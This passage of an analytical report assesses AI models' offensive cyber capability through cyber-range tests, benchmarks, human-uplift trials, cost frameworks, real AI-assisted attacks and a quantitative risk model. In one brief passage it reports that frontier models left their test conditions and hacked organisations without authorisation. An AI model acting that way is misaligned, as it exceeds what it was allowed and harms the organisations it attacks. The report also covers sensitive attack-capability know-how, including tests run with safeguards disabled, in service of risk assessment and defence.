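This could matter, since the goal of the test was a credential and intruders commonly collect others on the way. The size of the effect depends on how often the models took login details from a computer's memory rather than by other means. A company running these protections is in at least one way harder to attack than Zero Energy was.

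The software on the range also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. It was therefore at most a few months out of date, as software at many real companies is. After the test, the NCSC advised installing patches within hours rather than days, which suggests that most organisations do not already do so.

#### A narrow goal

The models only had to recover one password hash. A criminal who wanted money would also have to find valuable data, copy it out unnoticed or lock the company's files, and then negotiate a payment.

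The goal was narrow, but it was important because the hash gives control of the Windows systems in the company's most sensitive section. An intruder with that control has already overcome most of the technical barriers to the data there. Most of what the test leaves out is the part of a crime where detection, judgement and dealing with people matter more.

#### A small and tidy network

Zero Energy has no real users, no cloud identity providers (outside services that check who a user is), and none of the old systems that organisations accumulate. AISI itself calls a network that runs entirely on a company's own premises "unusual today".

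These differences can make a real network harder or easier to attack. Clutter gives an agent more to search through, and the agents on PACEbench did worse once there were several machines to choose from. But old, unmaintained machines are often the easiest to break into, and real users choose weak passwords and fall for tricks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

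Attacking cloud systems takes partly different knowledge, and Zero Energy reveals little about whether a model has it.

#### Safeguards disabled

AISI tested versions of the models without the safeguards that make public versions refuse or block cyberattacks. The result measures what the models can do, and a member of the public who asks the released model to attack a company should get much less help.

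How long this difference protects anyone depends on how soon open models catch up, since anyone can download their parameters and remove any safeguards. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and expects them to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That may be slightly early for attacks on whole networks. In AISI's earlier comparison, both open models did worse on The Last Ones than their scores on single tasks suggested, so a lag measured mainly on single tasks would understate how far behind they are on long attacks.

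### A floor, and what it does not prove

AISI treats the result as a minimum. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve it. Engadget also quotes the institute as saying the new behaviour it observed suggests the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog".

This reading is right about the models' ability under the test's conditions, but it doesn't apply to real attacks as a whole. More tokens or a better scaffold can only raise the score on Zero Energy, but a real company also differs from the test in ways that can make success less likely, such as having alert staff. The result is a floor for attacks on networks like Zero Energy from a similar starting point.

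The NCSC published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. In it, Haigh says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He also says, as already mentioned, that the result does not prove reliable success against any hardened organisation or an ability to evade a capable security team.

Haigh nevertheless goes further than the test. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. This is an expert's judgement across the inference gap, much like those in SaferAI's pilot, but it starts from far better evidence. It relies on comparing Zero Energy's security with that of the organisations the NCSC advises, which the NCSC is well placed to do. The claim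 is also modest, because "some share" could be small.

Haigh advises reducing what is reachable from the internet, patching quickly, monitoring continuously and preparing to isolate compromised systems, and acknowledges that none of this is new. His only new advice is to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Real products with their defences in place

Even a carefully built simulated network contains only what its designers chose to include. Tests on real products avoid this problem. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that gives agents current phones, databases, web browsers and other software, with no planted weaknesses or suggested route. Each challenge specifies the system, the agent's starting access and the outcome it must achieve, such as reading a protected file. The benchmark confirms success using a hidden value that becomes visible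 only when the agent achieves that outcome.

With no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a solution at all. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and the strength of its protections, and sorts the challenges into four bands. It checks the predictions against the results afterwards. Irregular gave the same version of the benchmark to two OpenAI models:

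| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In total, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This large improvement is consistent with the results on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

The difficulty bands are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Below the Elite band, the predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. A statement such as "the model solves 39% of hard challenges" therefore means little by itself, but comparing the two models is still sound because they faced the same set.

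GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the product's makers did not know about. One in a widely used database system allowed an attacker with network access to run commands on the server. This is a stronger result than solving any CTF challenge, because the flaw exists outside the test. The 86 successes may not all have been discoveries of this kind, since some FrontierCyber challenges use older versions with known flaws.

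Irregular also tested at least one product without its full protection. In the browser challenge it describes, it had switched off the sandbox, which confines any code a web page runs. GPT-6 Astra's attack worked inside the browser, but against an ordinary installation it would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Irregular concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's finding that the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run, but the two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". A company network contains many machines, accounts and settings, and an attacker needs to find only one combination that its designers overlooked. Specialists have spent years securing phones and browsers, so one with all its protections running has far fewer mistakes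 to find. A model can therefore be good at finding gaps between components before it can defeat the best-protected component directly.

Outsiders can't examine the challenges, and Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI. But OpenAI had no obvious interest in making its model look more dangerous than it was. Irregular is also reporting the new flaws to the makers of the affected products, who can check whether they are real.

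### A cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* fills part of the gap that Zero Energy left. It describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's own cloud research platform, a separate duplicate where engineers try out changes. The copy had the same settings and detection systems as the live platform but no real users or data. The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to read.

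Several models found serious flaws that AISI's engineers had not known about. The most important finding was a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found it for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers described the attack as comprehensible but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

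The target was a working platform that competent people had built for their own use, which makes the exercise more realistic than a cyber range in that respect. But it is weaker evidence about autonomous attackers. AISI used three methods, ranging from automatic code review to a security researcher approving each of the model's actions. Both the autonomous agent and the human-guided model found the five-step attack, but AISI does not say which did so for under £150, or how often an agent would find it in repeated runs. The attacker also started as a trusted researcher, with access that most outsiders would not have.

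The code review shows that a model's reports can be wrong when no flag confirms success. It produced the most reports that the model rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. The code review was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because the reports had to be checked. A criminal who relied on such reports would have the same problem and would know less about the system.

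### A live university network

The most realistic authorised test, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), took place on a university's computer science networks, with real users and about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and a range of AI agents looked for vulnerabilities using accounts with student-level permissions, under rules that forbade destructive actions. The professionals agreed to work for at least ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longest-running agents' work.

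Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for its seriousness and technical complexity. The best agent used a new scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs several others and a separate component checks findings before submission. It used a mixture of models from several developers and came second with a score of 95.2, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine professionals.

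Any such scoring system is partly arbitrary, but ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on it. ARTEMIS would also have come second on seriousness alone, and third on complexity alone. The winner had studied the network's public side before the official start, which may have widened their lead.

The comparison between scaffolds is the most directly relevant to transfer. The table includes the three scaffold-model combinations that also have a Cybench score. CyAgent is the agent from the original Cybench study.

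| Agent | Cybench | Live network score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

GPT-5 did almost equally well on Cybench with either scaffold, but on the live network it scored nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to planning and organisation, which a single puzzle hardly tests. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for 16. With CyAgent, the model with the better Cybench score did slightly worse on the live network, though one run of each model is too few to rank them.

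A risk assessor who had only the Cybench scores would have rated the two GPT-5 agents as equally dangerous, because these CTF scores did not measure the scaffold's effect on long, open-ended work. The model's skills did transfer to a real network when it had a suitable scaffold. Two other scaffolds found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them.

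Clutter also made the agents' findings less reliable. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while nearly half of the reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong. With the mixture of models, nine of 11 reports were valid. When no flag confirms success, an agent has to judge its own findings, and an attacker who acts on false ones wastes time and may attract attention. The agents also had difficulty with programs that require a graphical interface.

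The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so they are well behind those that solved Zero Energy. The study also measured how well agents find and exploit individual vulnerabilities, without requiring them to carry an attack through to a particular goal or avoid detection.

Skill of the kind seen in tests has also worked on production systems without anyone's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI models (not including Astra, according to OpenAI) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test conditions and hacked several organisations that year.

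### Networks with people who respond

On the university network, a researcher followed each agent's actions and could stop it, and a member of the IT department monitored the logs. They were there to prevent accidents. They knew about the test and had no reason to block an agent that kept to the rules, so the study does not show what would have happened if they had tried to keep it out.

None of the other tests had an active opponent either. On Zero Energy, nobody investigated alerts, changed passwords or disconnected machines. The lack of defenders is the most important of AISI's caveats, because defenders can undo progress that an attacker has already made, for example by changing a password the attacker was using. A network that is only hardened stays the same while the agent searches for a mistake.

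Three results provide partial evidence about how easily defenders would notice an agent. The most direct comes from the evasion category in Irregular's set of shorter challenges, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. In the other two categories, GPT-6 Astra reached 100%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The evasion figures are rough because the whole set has only 22 challenges, but they suggest that stealth may not improve as quickly as other hacking skills.

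AISI's cloud exercise suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the defender's tools. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system correctly flagged some of it as suspicious, including repeated attempts to take on other identities, though alerts only help if someone acts on them in time. Judging by its description, AISI did not ask its agents to avoid detection, so a stealthier attempt might have triggered fewer alerts.

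The agents in *AgentCyberRange* triggered decoy systems. Like the advanced monitoring result, this suggests that agents can be conspicuous. All three results measure whether an attack leaves signs, not whether a security team would recognise them and remove the intruder.

Speed matters much more when defenders are trying to find and remove the intruder. Suppose that they are equally likely to succeed in any hour and need a day on average. The chance that an attack lasting T hours finishes first is then e^(−T/24). That chance is about 17% for GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, about 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, and about 80% for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

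The one-day average is only an illustration. A real team's chance of noticing an attack would depend on what the agent did as well as how long it took. A faster attack may be noisier, and an agent that expected opposition might deliberately slow down. But the calculation shows why a perfect score on an undefended range is an incomplete measure. Success rates on Zero Energy don't distinguish the two Astra models, yet under these assumptions the newer one would beat the defenders three times as often.

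Evaluators could measure this directly by repeating a range with a security team on duty and recording when the team first noticed the agent, when they removed it and how far it had got. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses a version of this design with AI defenders. Irregular lists detection pressure as a possible addition to FrontierCyber, meaning that an agent would have to reach its goal without setting off particular alerts. A human team would be a harder test than a list of alerts because it can set traps and learn from the agent's earlier moves. It would also cost more, because a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasts longer than a working day and evaluators need many runs to estimate a success rate.

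## Does greater capability make attackers more productive?

A capable model can make each attack more likely to succeed, let an attacker carry out more attacks in the same time, or put harder and richer targets within reach. Official accounts of the AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 mostly describe attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more often. Nobody has yet measured how much more attackers achieve overall with AI.

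### Three kinds of gain

Suppose a gang attempts ten attacks a year, succeeds in two and takes $50,000 each time, making $100,000. If a model raises its success rate from 20% to 30%, the gang makes $150,000. If the model instead lets it attempt twenty attacks at the old success rate, it makes $200,000. If the model lets it attack companies that pay $250,000 each, it makes $250,000 even if only one of its ten attacks succeeds.

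These gains multiply when they occur together. Twenty attacks with a 30% success rate bring in $300,000. But attempting more attacks can also lower the success rate. If the gang uses an agent to attack fifty companies with little preparation and its success rate falls to 4%, it ends the year with two successes, as before.

A model can also increase the number of attackers by helping people who could not carry out attacks before. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) includes this in "capability uplift", which means better skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks. It uses "throughput uplift" for greater speed and scale.

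CTFs and cyber ranges provide evidence about how likely attackers are to succeed and how difficult a target they can compromise. They provide much less evidence about throughput, which depends on the time and money a whole operation takes, including the parts that models don't perform.

### Why a faster step need not mean a faster operation

Suppose an operation takes a gang 100 hours, 60 of them technical work, and a model makes the technical work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to six, but the other 40 remain, so the operation takes 46 hours and is about 2.2 times faster. In general, if technical work takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes k times faster, then:

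overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making the technical work a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to about 2.5, which is the limit even if that work took no time. Halving the other 40 hours would raise it to 3.8. So once a model is good at the technical part, further gains on hacking tests may matter less than whether it can also choose victims, write to them or negotiate a ransom. Experts in a later SaferAI Delphi study also named non-technical barriers.

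The formula can understate the gain when attackers spend part of the remaining time waiting. If 30 of the 40 hours are spent waiting for a victim to reply, the gang can start another attack in the meantime. Its labour per attack falls from 70 hours to 16, even if someone watches the model throughout, so it could run more than four times as many attacks at once. Computing costs would seldom limit the number, since the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168.

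In ordinary software development, AI has also increased activity more than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If the whole gap came from steps that AI did not speed up, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is only a rough illustration, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding and 180% is the top of the range.

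Criminals may find it easier than companies to turn faster coding into output, because malware needs no documentation or customer support. But unlike software companies, criminals have opponents trying to stop their product from working.

### RAND's tests of people and agents

The best evidence about what a person gains from using AI models comes from the trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three complete attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave half of the participants AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the others as a control group.

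Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the models. Contests don't assign teams at random. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, about 73% of the teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The teams registered in one category or the other, so those with AI may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams, but SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the reverse.

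#### What people gained

RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing the attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the models had no effect. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that about a quarter of them completed the chain. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 19 percentage points between the groups, so the trial would probably fail to detect a real gain of 18 points. The finding is firmer for the harder chains, at least about full completion, because people using the chatbots of 2025 did not complete them.

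Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given novices some basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. If that is right, chatbots like these would do more to increase the number of people who try hacking than to improve what experienced attackers can do.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the speed-up for any one novice would be larger than 2.2 times.

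Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial measured the uplift from models with safeguards on. An attacker using an open model without safeguards would have avoided this delay, though the open models in 2025 were also weaker.

#### What agents did on the same challenges

RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. A person intervened only when a process stopped responding.

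| | Trial with people | Test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chatbots available by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| Who did the hacking | The participants, with or without AI advice | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Outcome | No significant uplift; hard chains almost never completed | Every challenge solved, for under $20 in total |

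The results are compatible because the newer models worked as agents rather than as chatbots. When a chatbot suggests a command, the participant has to run it, notice if it fails and describe the failure accurately. An agent runs commands and responds to errors itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. The two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from this and how much comes from better models. RAND could separate the two effects by running GPT-5 as an agent on the same challenges, or by giving new participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

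The trial with people measures how much AI helps a person, since it compares people who had AI with people who did not. The agent test measures only what the agent can do, but Sperisen and colleagues infer from it that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible, because novices almost never completed the hard challenges before and the prompts needed no expertise. But security researchers ran the test, and a novice might give up on the installation or fail to notice that a process had stopped. A trial that gave agents to novices would show how often that happens.

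One agent also used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired. At least one of the recorded times and costs may therefore be too low for an attacker who starts from nothing.

Trials with people also take so long that their results soon become outdated. By the time RAND published this one in May 2026, agents could already solve the challenges that its participants had failed to solve. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The paper lists standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure among the emerging solutions to their problems. Both should make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears.

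### Where could AI remove most of the cost?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 cases catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. The abstract describes them as AI involvement in cyber incidents, but they are attempts to use AI in attacks, and the figure doesn't show how many succeeded. People asked for help researching known flaws, adding encryption to malware and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. The cases are good evidence of what attackers want help with, but only weak evidence of how much that help achieved.

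From this and other records of attacks, the team chose seven patterns:

- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which overloads a website or network with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which passes commands to a database through a web application;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers.

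#### The expensive stages

The team next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that consume much of an attacker's resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the cost for a typical Google security expert to repeat each stage without AI. The team converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

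| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Building malware and other attack tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Researching the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Achieving the final goal, such as stealing data | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivering the malware | 8.3% | 4 |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installing the malware so that it stays | 3.2% | 2 |

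With these shares, the speed-up formula can also be applied to money. If AI made the tools free, an attacker could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks on the same budget. If it cut the cost of both the tools and the research, the two most expensive stages, to a tenth, the attacker could afford about twice as many. A much larger increase would require the other stages to become cheaper too.

The estimates are rough because at most two experts costed each attack. They also cover some of the most damaging attacks in history, not ordinary crime. SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Comparing salaries also understates how much a model helps a gang that can't hire a malware writer at any price, because the model lets the gang do something it couldn't do before.

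#### From bottlenecks to tests

Finally, the team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the bottlenecks, using 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. The model solved 11 of them, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information, and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities.

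That conclusion dates from early 2025 and is based on a fairly small model. Avoiding detection was Gemini's best area but GPT-6 Astra's worst in Irregular's later tests. The challenges differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models' strengths have changed and that each time models improve, evaluators have to work out again where AI saves attackers the most effort.

A solve rate also doesn't measure how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. A model that completes 30% of malware tasks may cut costs by much more than 30% if it fails quickly and obviously, or by much less if someone has to check every result. The framework calls for comparing completion times with and without AI, which would come closer to measuring productivity than solve rates do.

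### What attackers have done with AI

#### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report on the campaign, calls the group behind it GTG-1002. According to a summary of the report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently.

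According to Irregular, the human operators still chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. They had reason to check, because Claude sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist or misdescribed the data it had found. Irregular judges that the system significantly increased the effectiveness and throughput of an already skilled team.

The 80–90% figure doesn't measure how much more productive AI made the attackers. If people did 10–20% of the work and their part took as long as before, the formula gives a maximum speed-up of five to ten times, but only if the percentage refers to the time the work would have taken without AI. If it counts individual actions, thousands of quick commands by the model could outnumber a few decisions that took people days. Also, nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have attacked without Claude. The campaign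 does show that a capable team found it worthwhile to hand most of the execution to a model, and it gives a good picture of how they divided the work.

#### The attacks on governments in late 2026

In November 2026 the European Commission, Canada and the UK each reported an attack in which they believed AI had played a part.

The Commission made the firmest claim. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said its investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). He did not name the tool, but Politico identified it as ARTEX, a freely available program that directs language models through the steps of a security test. The Commission took several applications offline, and at the time of the briefing it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff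 as a whole.

Canada's foreign minister was more cautious, saying that the activity on government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The attackers had breached an online system for export permits, which the government restored three days after discovering the breach.

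The cyber attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took some pension and benefit services offline for more than 48 hours. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, attributed it to AI tools because of the "speed and nature of the activity", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating this assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence, since conventional scanning programs are also fast. Logs showing that the attacker adapted each attempt to the result of the last would be much stronger evidence.

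No official has quantified how much of the work the AI did in any of the three attacks. The attacks are good evidence that attackers use these tools on important targets, but they can't show whether the same people would have succeeded without the tools.

IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the agency, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. In DeepMind's terms, this is throughput uplift with little capability uplift.

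The weaknesses include default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Finding them takes far less skill than solving Zero Energy, so attackers probably didn't need the strongest models. A risk assessment based only on the top scores could miss this kind of harm, which depends more on whether an adequate model is cheap and easy to use.

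The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX and similar tools. The makers designed these tools for legitimate testers, who may own some of the machines. The users include professionals as well as petty criminals. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to Chinese and North Korean hacking groups, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

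Higher throughput can also change who gets attacked. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only automated scans. Cheap agents can examine a small organisation's forgotten websites and old code as closely as a person would. If Roth is right, the new targets are often poorer ones that were not previously worth a skilled attacker's time. The article also notes that the tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which probably makes them less likely to succeed against an organisation that watches its network closely.

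#### Have successful attacks increased?

British incident figures do not yet show an increase. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports 429 for the previous year, nearly half of them nationally significant. Both counts fell in a year when models became much better at hacking.

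This is weak evidence against uplift. The period ended just before the rise that the NCSC reports from September, and the totals depend on which victims ask for help and how the agency classifies incidents. The counts might also have fallen further without AI-assisted attacks.

In Norway, by contrast, successful operations against businesses tripled in six months, according to the head of the country's security authority, quoted in Evans (2026), *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack*. He does not attribute the rise to AI in the quoted statement, and changes in international politics could also explain it.

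National totals like these depend on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. A better measure would be the number of intrusions each known group attempts and completes before and after it adopts agents. Security firms that investigate breaches have some of the necessary records, although they would see failed attempts less often than successful ones.

### Defenders gain too

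An attacker's success rate depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's skill. If the gang with ten attacks a year doubles its attempts while better defences halve its success rate to 10%, it still succeeds twice a year. Sperisen and colleagues similarly point out that CTFs measure what attackers gain from models but not what defenders gain from the same models.

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code and settings before an attacker does, with full access and staff who know the system. AISI's engineers did this when a model found the five-step attack on their cloud platform. Repairing a flaw also blocks every attacker who might have used it, whereas an attacker has to find a way into each new target. NCSC New Zealand recommends using AI to find vulnerabilities, with experienced people to guide and check it. But it warns that AI shortens the time between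 a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, which leaves organisations less time to install the repair.

Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well. If a company needs two days to find a flaw and eight to test and install the repair, a model that finds the flaw instantly saves only a fifth of the time. Dave Chismon, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks this kind of constraint favours attackers for now. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he says that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do because they risk breaking the systems they protect, and that the obstacles are more about organisational politics than technology. He would start by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person rather than changing a system.

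Some useful defences don't depend on reacting quickly. Among large organisations, 88% of the incidents in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and flaws in remote services. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. He therefore wants organisations to remove every service, account and connection they don't need, so that an agent has less to attack, however fast it works.

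## How are expert estimates combined into a risk figure for a whole attack?

SaferAI, which ran the 2025 pilot, estimates the harm that a whole type of attack causes in a year by multiplying quantities such as how often the attack is attempted, how often it succeeds and how much harm each success does. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine scenarios and estimates how much AI adds to the harm in each. Most of the numbers used in these calculations are judgements that nobody can yet check.

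| Scenario | Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A lone amateur | Changes the bank details on a real invoice |
| Data breach | One to three people | Buys stolen passwords, copies data and demands money |
| Access broker | One to three people | Installs password-stealing malware and sells the access |
| Denial of service | About ten professionals | Knocks a bank or similar business offline |
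| Ransomware, small company | About ten professionals | Copies and encrypts the company's data |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | Copies and encrypts the company's data |
| Small infrastructure | A leading state institution | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers |
| Large infrastructure | A leading state institution | Cuts power to about a million customers |
| Espionage | A top state cyber unit | Steals weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

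The SaferAI team chose these nine from a much larger set of combinations of attacker, target and method. It favoured common, realistic attacks and kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of this selection, a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is weaker evidence about attacks in general.

### Four numbers multiplied together

For each scenario, the team estimates the number of attackers (A), the attempts each makes in a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (D):

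annual harm = A × N × P × D

The team's most detailed example is ransomware against small companies. A gang of about ten people rents its ransomware from a larger criminal operator. It breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, copies the company's data and encrypts the originals, then demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private. The team estimates that without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

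The 6.4% is itself a product. To divide the attack into steps, the team uses ATT&CK, a catalogue by the non-profit organisation MITRE that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. It leaves out three and treats two preparatory ones as certain to succeed. The gang has to succeed at all nine of the others:

| Step | Chance without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
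| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important machines and files | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% |

Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, the total changes in proportion to any one of them. The experts in the pilot started from a 25% chance that a criminal group's malware would work. If a model raises that chance to 35% and nothing else changes, the total harm is multiplied by 35/25, or 1.4. A scenario that cost $102 million a year would then cost about $143 million.

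Small gains also compound. If AI made success at each of the nine steps 10% more likely, the harm would rise by a factor of 1.1^9, or about 2.4. But a step that usually succeeds has little room for improvement. Making sure that malicious code always runs would double the harm, while making sure that data collection always succeeds would add only 11%.

#### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The team asks experts how likely each step is to succeed if the one before it did. This is enough if attackers must complete every earlier step first, but real attacks are less orderly. An attacker may gain new rights and spread to new machines several times, and the experts have to combine all these occasions into one figure.

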